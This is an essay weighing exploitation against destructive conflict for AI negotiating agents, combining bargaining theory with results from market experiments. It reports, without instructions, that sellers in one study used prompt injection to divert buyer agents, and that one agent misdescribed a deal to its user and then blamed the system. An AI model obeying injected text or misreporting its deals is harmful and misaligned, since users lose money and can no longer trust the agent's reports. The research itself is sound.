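# Exploitation or Destructive Conflict: Which Is the Greater Danger as AI Agents Gain Capability and Resources

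## The two failures and a single bargaining game that contains both

An AI agent is an AI system that acts and makes deals on behalf of a person, a firm or a state, called its principal. It may bargain over the price of a used car today, and perhaps over energy, contracts or borders later. It may fail its principal by giving too much away, or by holding out until the bargaining collapses into a fight that leaves everybody worse off. Making an agent more willing to yield tends to reduce the risk of a fight but also makes the agent easier to exploit. Which danger deserves more worry depends on how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

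A shopping agent can give away money its user could have kept. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had language models haggle as buyers and sellers over cars, electronic devices and houses. Each buyer's agent knew the list price and its user's budget, and was told to get the lowest price it could and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Some agents revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then based its offers on the budget, even when it was above the list price, and the buyer's agent accepted. In a hypothetical case, a user with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 laptop might pay $1,100.

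The stronger models in that experiment avoided this blunder, and all of its models are now old. Losing to a better bargainer is harder to avoid. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. When the small model Haiku 4.5 bought from the larger Opus 4.5, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus acted for both sides. Part of that gap may reflect differences in the goods traded. Anthropic estimates that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer for the same item, when the average price across the market was about $20. Employees with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as the other employees did.

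The other case is imaginary. Two powerful AI systems, acting for rival states, have to divide a resource that both states need. Each commits irreversibly to demanding 60% of it before learning the other's demand. The demands add up to 120%, and the negotiation turns into a war. Each state would have done better to accept the 40% that the other's demand left. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say future AI systems might advise or negotiate in high-stakes military decisions, and they name inconsistent demands on a resource as one way conflict can start.

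In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) gives an everyday version of this story. He imagines a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and a buyer and a seller bargain by letter. Each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives, the offers are incompatible, and there is no sale. The logic is the same as for the two states, but here failure means only one lost sale.

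### Definitions

*Exploitation* means that a counterpart gets an agent to accept much worse terms than it could have had. A buyer who pays less than the list price may still have been exploited if the seller would have accepted far less. How much worse the terms must be is a matter of judgement. Overpaying by a couple of dollars on a $20 item is a borderline case, but doing so on every purchase for years is a clearer case of exploitation.

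*Conflict* means an outcome that destroys value, so that every party would have preferred some available agreement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton uses nearly the same test for AGIs (artificial general intelligences, hypothetical systems with abilities across all domains). He calls conflict between them costly when all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one that came about. Hammond and colleagues use a slightly wider test. In settings where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash, they count any outcome off the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Their test therefore includes cases where only one party could have gained, at no one else's expense. Under either test, conflict includes lawsuits and the exhaustion of a fishery by its users, as well as war.

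The frontier also separates the two failures. A buyer who overpays and the seller who benefits may well be on it, because the only way to make the buyer better off is to take money back from the seller. Two states at war over a river are far inside it.

A *threat* is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other gives in. Schelling distinguishes threats from plain statements of what one would do anyway, such as a country's declaration that it will fight if attacked. The interesting kind of threat is to do something that the threatener would have no incentive to do, either before the event or after it, because it would hurt both sides. The threatener benefits only if the prospect of this harm makes the target give in, in which case there is no need to carry out the threat.

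Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, laid out the possibilities as a game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener accepts or punishes. If the victim complies, it gives up something it would otherwise have kept, and the result is exploitation. If it resists and the threatener accepts, the threat was empty. If it resists and the threatener punishes, the result is an *executed threat*, a threatened harm that the threatener carries out because the victim did not give in. The same threat can therefore end in either of the two failures, depending on what the victim does. A victim that always complies will never have a threat executed against it, but it will presumably receive many threats.

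Carrying out a punishment also harms the threatener, so the target has reason to doubt the threat. The usual remedy is a *commitment*, a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can verify. Schelling gives the example of union officials who work their members up over a $2 wage until the officials could not accept less even if they wanted to. Commitments also have peaceful uses. For example, others can safely lend money to a company that they can take to court. Commitments become dangerous when they are incompatible, which can happen when each party binds itself without knowing what the other has done.

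An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Researchers who study s-risks give conflict priority over exploitation, mainly because very powerful agents might threaten to cause such suffering and then carry out the threat.

### The demand game

One small game covers all of this. An agent and a counterpart bargain over a stake worth V, and the agent's principal must choose in advance how its agent will bargain. A soft agent accepts whatever share s the counterpart leaves it, so the principal receives sV, and by assumption a soft agent never ends up in a fight. A hard agent demands a larger share, h. Usually the counterpart gives way and the principal receives hV. With probability q, however, the counterpart has made an incompatible demand and will not back down. The principal then gets nothing from the stake and also suffers damage D. The number q is the *clash probability*,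 and D divided by V is the *damage-to-stake ratio*.

The soft policy brings in sV for certain. The hard policy brings in, on average, (1 − q)hV − qD. The hard policy is therefore better for the principal when

(1 − q)hV − qD > sV.

Moving everything that contains q to one side gives (h − s)V > q(hV + D), and so the hard policy is better only if

**q < (h − s)V / (hV + D).**

The numerator is what the agent gains if it asks for more and gets it. The denominator is the difference between its payoff when its demand is met and its payoff in a clash.

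In an illustration with invented numbers, the stake is 100, the soft agent gets 30% of it and the hard agent demands 60%.

| Damage D | Damage-to-stake ratio | Hard policy is better only if q is below | Successes that make up for one clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 2.8% | about 34 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 0.3% | about 334 |

The last column expresses the threshold as the number of successes the hard agent needs to offset one clash. Each success earns it 30 more than the soft agent would have got. A clash with damage of 1,000 leaves it 1,030 behind the soft agent, so offsetting that clash takes 1,030 / 30, or a little over 34, successes.

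The first row of the table covers shopping, where failed haggling loses only the sale, so an agent risks little by being stubborn. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a seller agent that learned, through trial and reward, to reject some offers and counter others. It captured more of the available margin than general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, which closed plenty of deals but made substantial concessions. Even in shopping, though, too much stubbornness can reduce total profit. Among the sellers that Zhu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on completed sales but completed so few that its total profit fell below GPT-4.1's. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o-mini, because some buyers' budgets were below the seller's cost and it was right to refuse them.

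The lower rows represent the situation of the two states. There, a hard agent can do worse than a soft one even if its demand succeeds 95 times out of 100. With damage of 1,000, the hard agent earns its principal 7 on average (57 from the successes, less 50 from the clashes), while the soft agent earns 30.

With damage of 1,000, the threshold is 2.8% if the soft agent gets 30%. It drops to 1.9% if the soft agent gets 40%, which is what a counterpart demanding 60% would leave it, and rises to 4.7% if the soft agent gets only 10%. These quite large differences in the soft agent's share change the threshold by a factor of two or three, while a tenfold increase in damage changes it by a factor of nearly ten. The choice between the policies therefore depends mostly on the damage-to-stake ratio and the clash probability, and these are the two quantities that most need estimating.

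The absolute size of the stake, however, does not matter by itself. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by V gives (h − s) / (h + D/V), which is the same for a quarrel over $10 as for one over $10 billion if the damage grows in proportion. Being richer does not by itself give agents more reason to be soft, but they do have more reason if their capacity for destruction grows faster than the value of what they bargain over.

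An agent can lose no more than the stake to exploitation in a single deal, but the damage from conflict has no such limit. Schelling pointed out that a deterrent threat cannot be too large unless its size makes it unbelievable, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. That argument weakens if threats can misfire, because a prudent threatener will then choose the smallest threat that works. Even so, the harm could be far out of proportion to the dispute.

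Extortion fits into the same game. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay from the s-risk literature, observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The two parties in effect negotiate a price for not carrying out the threat. A target that pays is the soft agent, and one that refuses is the hard agent, with D as the threatened harm and q as the chance that the threatener means it. Unlike a failed sale, failed extortion leaves the target worse off than if it had never met the other party.

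Bargaining theorists have long known this threshold. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen used the same fraction to measure how much risk of conflict a bargainer will tolerate. He divided what the bargainer would lose by accepting the other side's offer by what it would lose if talks broke down. In his theory, the party with the lower tolerance makes the next concession. The theory assumes that both sides see the costs of disagreement identically. *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining* (Crawford, 1980) showed that small departures from this assumption can change the result drastically, depending on how optimistic the parties' beliefs about those costs are. An agent that has D slightly wrong may therefore misjudge which side will yield.

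The clash probability q also depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose a tenth of all counterparts have locked in demands of 60% and the rest give way. A hard agent then has a clash probability of 10%, and with damage of 1,000 its principal loses 46 on average. If other principals also switch to hard agents, q rises for all of them.

Greater damage does not always make conflict less likely, as in the bargaining game that Baliga and Sjöström (2019) analysed in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*. In that game, when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, toughness on one side makes toughness more attractive to the other. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down. We therefore can't infer q from D alone and need to estimate it separately.

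Because the game compares averages, it also leaves out whether a party can recover from a loss, which matters for the largest conflicts. A merchant with thousands of sales can make up for a bad one, but a state that loses a catastrophic war does not get another 34 negotiations in which to recover.

### Private and social loss

The calculations so far have counted only the principal's payoff, and the result is different for society. Exploitation mostly moves value from one party to another. When the soft agent settles for 30 out of 100, the counterpart gets the other 70, and the total is the same as under an even split. Conflict destroys the stake and does further damage. If, again for illustration, the hard policy carries a 2% chance of a clash that does 1,000 of damage to each side, the principal can expect 38.8 instead of 30, but the expected total for the two parties falls from 100 to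 58. If only the total matters, hard bargaining in this game is never worth any risk of a clash, because whatever the principal gains by it, the counterpart loses. A principal may therefore regard exploitation as the greater danger and have its agent bargain hard, even though everyone else has reason to prefer that it didn't.

The contrast is less clean in practice. Zhu and colleagues model haggling as a zero-sum game, in which the roughly 2% extra that most of the weaker buyers' agents paid goes to the sellers. In Anthropic's market, however, people with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each. Some of those deals may have come at other participants' expense, but some were probably trades that a weaker agent would have missed, to the loss of both sides. Many people would also object to a steady transfer from those who can afford only a weak agent to those who can afford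 a strong one, even if the total stayed the same. Counting the harm to bystanders would widen the contrast again, because D includes only what the principal suffers and neither side's calculation covers the bystanders to a war.

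## Measuring what exploitation costs the users of today's agents

The simplest way to measure what a weak agent costs its user is to have a stronger agent bargain over the same item, under the same instructions, and compare the prices. In Anthropic's market, Haiku 4.5 sold an employee's broken folding bike for $38. In a parallel copy of the market, Opus 4.5 sold it to the same buyer for $65, so by this measure the weaker model cost the seller $27.

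A comparison like this will usually understate exploitation. The best price a seller could have got depends on the buyer's limit, which a sensible buyer keeps secret. The second sale shows that this buyer would pay $65, but a better seller might have got $70. A single pair of prices also depends heavily on luck, so the method needs many items.

Researchers who simulate a market set the limits themselves, so they can compare an agent's deal with the best one available or with no deal at all. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of an AI buyer in an artificial market with two sellers, uses consumer surplus, or what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus its price. Consumer surplus is a better measure than how often the agent picks the right product, because an agent that chooses well nine times out of ten may lose more on the one bad purchase than it gained on the other nine.

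### The same goods with different agents

The bike was part of an experiment that Anthropic ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers went into the agents' instructions, and four copies of the market then ran in parallel with no human intervention. Opus represented everybody in two of them, and in the other two each employee was assigned Opus or Haiku with equal probability. The deals were carried out in only one market, which was all-Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in their goods and exchanged them.

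Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice. Anthropic compared the prices of the same item across its sales to remove the effect of some goods being more desirable than others. Sellers with Opus instead of Haiku earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. If the choice of model made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 3% and 1.5% of the time.

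Anthropic points out a weakness in the estimate. Participants got their models at random, but the agents chose which deals to pursue. If Opus was better at spotting good opportunities, some of the gap reflects that rather than better bargaining. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered and received $100 each to spend, so the market was not fiercely competitive.

Telling a weak agent to be tough may not make up for its weakness. In the experiment, items sold for roughly $6 more when the seller had asked for hard bargaining, but these employees had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to around $1, too little to distinguish from chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

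Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison for goods with a list price. They had nine models bargain over 50 products, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other. To express differences in skill in money, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak, and looked at 39 deals that all the pairings had closed. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the list price on average. The table gives the change in price when a weak model replaced it as buyer or seller.

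| Weak model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Shortfall in price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The list price may explain why the weak buyers lost so much less than the weak sellers. A buyer's agent that doesn't bargain pays the list price, which is only 6% or 7% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid. Nothing similar stops a seller's agent from conceding, at least until it reaches the wholesale cost. In Anthropic's market, where the goods were second-hand and had no official price, the weaker buyers overpaid by about 12%.

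Stating a loss as a percentage of the price can make it look smaller than it is, because most of the price is usually not negotiable. Suppose a car lists at $30,000 and the dealer would go no lower than $27,000. Overpaying by 2% of the list price costs the buyer $600, which is a fifth of the $3,000 open to negotiation. Similarly, a seller who gets $90 instead of $100 for goods that cost $80 loses 10% of the revenue but half of the profit.

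The 39 deals averaged about $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect houses rather than phones. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs because sellers don't publish them. Zhu and colleagues also kept only the deals that every pairing closed, which excludes cases where a weak agent failed to reach a deal at all.

They also found that buyers' agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Part of the gap arises because an agent whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount. But agents with plenty to spend also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget. A user who tells an agent how much money is in the account may therefore pay a higher price.

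### Whether users notice

The employees in Anthropic's market saw the results of all four copies before they answered a survey, but they didn't know how the copies differed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was about a fifth of a point higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

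Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two sets of purchases and sales, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. A split like that is quite likely if people had no real preference, but also if a modest majority noticed the difference. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people could recognise their worse deals. Some may have noticed but not cared, because a $3 difference may matter very little to someone who wants a snowboard.

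A user who knows about a deal only from the agent has even less information for judging it. In an example from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents were dividing up hats, books and a ball. One agent told its user that the user would get both hats and the ball, but the proposal gave the ball to the other side. The user, apparently also a language model, approved the deal based on this report. The agent then recognised its mistake in its written reasoning, but in its next message it blamed the system.

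If users don't notice such losses, they have no reason to complain or to switch to a better agent. Complaints and customer ratings are therefore poor evidence of how much exploitation occurs, and revealing it takes something like Anthropic's parallel markets.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

An agent can overpay by a few per cent, or it can accept a deal that leaves its principal worse off than walking away would. Zhu and colleagues tested for the second kind of loss by giving buyers' agents five budgets, from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal existed, so both agents should have given up.

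Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of cases overall and in almost 18.5% when facing the buyers with the least money. Other negotiations deadlocked, continuing until they reached the 30-round limit. Most of these involved weak buyers on low budgets, which kept asking for reductions after the seller had stated its minimum. A deadlock wastes computation, but where the buyer can't afford the seller's minimum it isn't conflict, because no deal would have left both sides better off.

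Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave nine models a harder problem. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate the number of units and the total price. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), but the supplier doesn't. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Both are given the profit formulas and told to reject any contract that would lose money.

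Liang and Xu sorted models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into three tiers and had each model bargain with a copy of itself. Baseline models, from an earlier generation, accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-tier models such as GPT-5-mini did so in 0.6%, and flagship models such as GPT-5.2 never did. Among the baseline models, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of these three, only Gemini 2.5 Flash can work through a problem at length before it answers. Liang and Xu suspect that this ability matters, although the two models without it are also the oldest in the test.

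Buyers made most of the mistakes (109 of 138) by agreeing to pay more than they could expect to earn. Suppose a buyer facing high demand takes 80 units for $4,700. Each unit costs $58.75 and resells at $60, so the contract appears slightly profitable. But demand varies, with a standard deviation of 10 units in this game. Sometimes customers want fewer than 80 units, and when they want more, the buyer has none left to sell. Expected sales are therefore only about 76 units, which bring in about $4,560, so the buyer loses $140 on average. A supplier's calculation is easier, since it only needs to multiply the quantity by $30.

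Whether such a contract counts as exploitation is debatable. The agent did worse than if it had refused, and its counterpart gained, but the cause was usually the agent's own arithmetic errors. The effect on society is much like that of exploitation, because little value is lost. Loss-making contracts reduced the two sides' combined profit by only about 0.6% of what was available, so the loser's money mostly went to the other party.

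Even models that rarely or never accept a loss differ in how much of the profit they keep. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the joint profit and a GPT-5-mini buyer kept 35.2%. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 52.3% and a GPT-5-mini buyer kept 41.9%. Subtracting these shares from 100% shows that a seller lost between 7 and 14 percentage points by using the weaker model. Using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 therefore cost a principal between 3 and 14% of the joint profit, depending on its role and its opponent.

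These figures allow a rough comparison of the two dangers in one experiment. A profitable contract was always available, so a negotiation that ended without one counts as a very mild kind of conflict. Only 1.1% of the negotiations between copies of the same model ended that way, losing about 1.1% of the available profit. Weak bargaining cost more, at least for the principal. Delay makes the comparison less clear. The agents took about three rounds, where ideal bargainers would have averaged 1.25. If profit had shrunk each round at the rate given in the agents' instructions, the delay and other inefficiencies would have destroyed about a third of it. However, rounds between AI agents last seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the one-third figure as a stress test.

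The more capable model doesn't always get the larger share of the profit. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept just 27.3% of the joint profit when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. In pairs of models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. A loss measured for one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to the loss for another.

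Instructions also mattered far more here than in Anthropic's market. Liang and Xu told both agents how fast each side's profit would shrink with delay. These stated costs of waiting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. Perhaps telling an agent to sound tough helps it much less than having both sides believe it would lose little by waiting.

Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards of real purchasing systems, such as human approval and automatic cost checks, so their rates describe the models on their own, not what companies lose. The question still matters in practice because, as they note, Walmart already uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

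### Dishonest sellers and first offers

In the experiments described so far, the sellers' agents sought a good price but had not been told to cheat. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when some sellers lie. In its simulated market, built at Microsoft, customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. A customer might want two particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

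Some losses in this market involved no dishonesty. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, they made worse choices from longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced the customers' total surplus by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

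To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of dishonest ones. Two kinds claimed invented awards or popularity, and a third warned of food poisoning at competitors. The other two used *prompt injection*, text disguised as a system instruction, to tell the agent to choose that business or avoid its rivals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the stronger form of prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and popularity also worked on the small models.

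Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted all the lies, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. So an agent that can recognise a trick may still fail to compare offers. The customer loses nothing by this if the offers are equally good, but misses out if a better one arrives a little later. If agents choose this way, businesses would have more reason to reply quickly than to cut their prices.

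Sellers can profit from such habits without being dishonest. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that the biases of AI agents are uniform and predictable, so sellers can exploit them without understanding the agents or intending harm. A shop whose faster replies bring in more sales will invest in faster replies, whether or not it knows why they work. Human shoppers' biases differ from person to person, but thousands of users may share the same model and therefore the same biases.

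The Magentic study used models from 2025 and earlier. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had twelve models, including several of the latest, use real digital money to buy financial data from simulated sellers. Some sellers quoted more than their listed price, and some asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought. Agents paid twice in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to, and accepted an inflated quote in 60 of 343.

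The averages again hide large differences between models, and a user isn't protected just because a model is recent. GPT-6 Astra encountered 127 traps and fell for none. GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine, even though it passed every task that tested whether it could stick to a budget.

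In one of these cases, the agent that refused to be cheated spent more. A seller demanded another $0.001 for a document the buyer had already paid for. Sonnet 5.5 paid and spent $0.013 in total. Opus 5.5 refused and bought the document from a different seller for $0.010, spending $0.022 in total. Opus passed the test and Sonnet failed. Giving in can be cheaper on a single purchase, and refusing saves money only if it discourages sellers from trying again, which a one-off test can't measure.

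Chen and colleagues also estimate that the twelve models waste between $21 and $71 of every $100 they spend, but very little of this waste comes from exploitation. For the model with the least waste, $19.60 of the $21 is the cost of research answers that missed marks, and almost all of that was spent on running the model. The sums at risk in each purchase were tiny, each model attempted each task only once, and the authors work for BlockRun, which operates the service the agents used to access their models.

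### The yearly cost to one household

The percentages from Zhu and colleagues and from Anthropic can give a rough idea of what a household might lose. The yearly loss is the amount the household spends through its agent in a year, times the share of that spending where the price is negotiable, times the rate of overpayment. For example, a household's agent might spend $20,000 a year.

| Share of spending open to bargaining | Loss at 2.1% (weak buyer, listed goods) | Loss at 12.2% (weak buyer, second-hand goods) |
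|---|---|---|
| 10% | $42 | about $240 |
| 50% | about $210 | about $1,220 |
| 100% | about $420 | about $2,440 |

The top row is probably the most realistic for now, because shops rarely haggle over groceries or clothes. The bottom-right figure applies only to a household that buys everything second-hand from skilled bargainers. Still, the share of prices open to negotiation might well rise if haggling takes the customer no effort. On a single large purchase, such as a $400,000 house, a weak agent that overpaid by 2.1% would lose the household about $8,400, as much as it would lose in 20 years of shopping at the same rate with every price negotiable.

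Some of the loss is offset by what users save by running a cheaper model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $2.20 per financial research question, compared with 1.5 cents for GPT-6 Luna. A $2.20 bill would use up most of the $2.45 that Opus saved on a typical item in Anthropic's market, though haggling over second-hand goods should take much less computation.

### Missing evidence

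None of these studies had people do the same shopping for themselves. They show what a user loses by having a weak agent instead of a strong one, but a weak agent might still do better than its user would have done alone. Many people dislike haggling and pay whatever the seller asks. For them, an agent that pays 2% more than the best model would may still save money.

The experiments also provide little evidence about sellers who learn. Zhu and colleagues studied single sales, Anthropic's market lasted a week, and Bansal and colleagues note that neither the agents nor the market in their simulation had to adapt to past results. A real seller could try thousands of tactics on the same model and keep the ones that work, which would probably raise the losses. But repeated dealing can also restrain a seller if cheated customers find out and stay away.

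The studies cover almost no large contracts. Zhu and colleagues' agents haggled over houses that existed only as descriptions and prices, and Liang and Xu's contracts were worth a few thousand dollars each. A contract for a power plant or a merger runs for years and has hundreds of terms besides the price, any of which could hide a bad concession. But lawyers would normally check such a contract before anybody signed it, so it is hard to guess whether agents would lose a larger or smaller percentage than they do on a bike.

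No one seems to have published a measurement of what users of live shopping agents have lost to better bargainers. One reason is that few people can use agents this way yet. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a customer could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, partly because of security rules and a lack of common standards. The best-known loss was a seller's. The University at Buffalo (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal story about an AI-run vending machine that lost money, though the machine also stocked a live fish, which suggests that bad purchasing was at least part of the problem.

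Losses may also be happening without leaving a usable trace. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt when its user had only asked it to find one. Each company involved can verify its own part of the transaction, but nothing in the records links the charge to the user's task. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. These records would show what an agent had agreed to and on whose instructions. To measure exploitation, a researcher would still need to know what a better agent would have paid.

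## Projecting exploitation losses as agents gain capability and resources

Three numbers give a rough projection of what users lose to exploitation in a year: the value of the deals that agents handle, the share of that value for which an agent faces a stronger bargainer, and the share it loses when it does. The yearly loss is

**value handled × share facing a stronger counterpart × share lost per deal.**

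If any of the three stays close to zero, so does the loss. But losses can grow even if agents get no worse at bargaining. If agents handle ten times as much money and nothing else changes, their users lose ten times as much.

### The value that agents handle

Estimates of how much agents buy differ enormously, mainly because they count different things. The largest count every sale that AI influenced. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that the software company Salesforce predicted AI would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion spent online worldwide in Cyber Week 2026, the days around Black Friday, compared with $67 billion a year earlier. That presumably includes people who asked a chatbot for gift ideas and then bought the gifts themselves. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in visits to US retail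 sites from AI services, but Adobe counted clicks on links, so many of those visitors were probably people too.

Purchases that agents complete themselves are much rarer. Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, found that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined around Black Friday but made well under 1% of all purchases, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Growth from this tiny base is fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts agents' orders in Cyber Week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season among merchants in its network. The average agent order was worth $218, compared with $98 for people buying directly, so agents' share of spending may be about twice their share of orders.

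One comparison suggests that people still do their most important shopping themselves. Coin-Turk reports that agents' spending through the payment company Stripe's digital wallet was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday. Total US online spending rose about 245% between the same two days. If Stripe's users are typical, agents' share of online spending fell on Black Friday, when the most money was at stake.

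Many people do not trust agents with money. In a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 consumers in four countries, covered in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Salesforce* (2026), 31% had tried a personal agent, but only 19% of those users, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, had used one at the payment stage. But attitudes differ between countries. Reuters, in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), cites figures showing that 8% of shoppers in the US buy through agents, compared with 39% in China.

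Forecasts for 2030 are much higher. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) projects that agents will make $300 billion to $500 billion of US online purchases, or 15% to 25% of the total. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes a Morgan Stanley range of $190 billion to $385 billion. These forecasts could easily be too high. EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* puts this year's sales through AI platforms at $19.74 billion, about 4% less than the firm projected in December 2025. The firm also lowered its growth outlook for 2027 and beyond.

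Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for business contracts, where a single deal can be far larger. Liang and Xu mention Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, whose systems manage purchasing negotiations for large buyers such as Boeing and BP. Companies may delegate to agents faster than households do, because they have thousands of small supplier contracts that nobody has time to negotiate.

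### How often the counterpart is stronger

There are no good data on how often an agent meets a better bargainer, but simple arithmetic can show how that might change as strong agents spread. Suppose a fraction p of the people in a market have a strong agent, everyone else has a weak one, and they meet at random. Someone with a weak agent faces a strong one in a fraction p of their deals, and 2p(1 − p) of all deals are unequal. That share is 18% when a tenth of people have strong agents, 50% when half do, and 18% again when nine-tenths do. Total exploitation therefore rises and then falls as strong agents spread, but the few people who still have weak agents lose in almost every deal.

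Shops and their customers don't meet at random, and shops have more reason to invest in good agents. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. A shop also spreads the cost of a good agent over thousands of sales. The merchants in PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* already spend an average of about 2% of revenue on how their products appear to AI systems and on measuring the results, although more than half spend less than 1%. In a Gartner survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, 39% of senior marketers said they had tailored product information, prices or offers for decisions made by machines.

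Fixed prices currently limit losses to exploitation. A shop that charges every customer the same price can't out-bargain anyone, however good its sales agent is, though the agent may still persuade customers to buy more. The share of value that a stronger bargainer could capture will therefore depend at least as much on whether shops start to haggle as on which models people use.

### Level and gap

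More capable agents avoid losses from plain blunders, such as accepting contracts that lose money, which the best models in Liang and Xu's experiment never did. Better models also found more of the available profit. Baseline models together secured 91.0% of it and flagship models 98.9%. How the two parties divide that profit depends more on the capability gap between them, which a general improvement in AI won't necessarily narrow.

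Economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model shows why. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a stake. If one rejects a proposal, it makes the next one, but the delay makes the stake worth less to both. A dollar received one round later is worth δ₁ to party 1 and δ₂ to party 2. Both numbers are below 1, and a higher number means more patience. Let x be the share that party 1 can secure when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 can secure when it proposes.

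Party 2 will accept any proposal that gives it at least as much as waiting a round to make its own, which is worth δ₂y. Party 1 offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

**x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).**

When each party loses little by waiting a round, it hardly matters who goes first. Party 1's share is then close to r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the fractions of the value that parties 1 and 2 lose per round. The table illustrates this with a buyer and a seller dividing $100 of profit.

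| Buyer's loss per round | Seller's loss per round | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about $33 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about $33 |
| 2% | 0.5% | about $20 |

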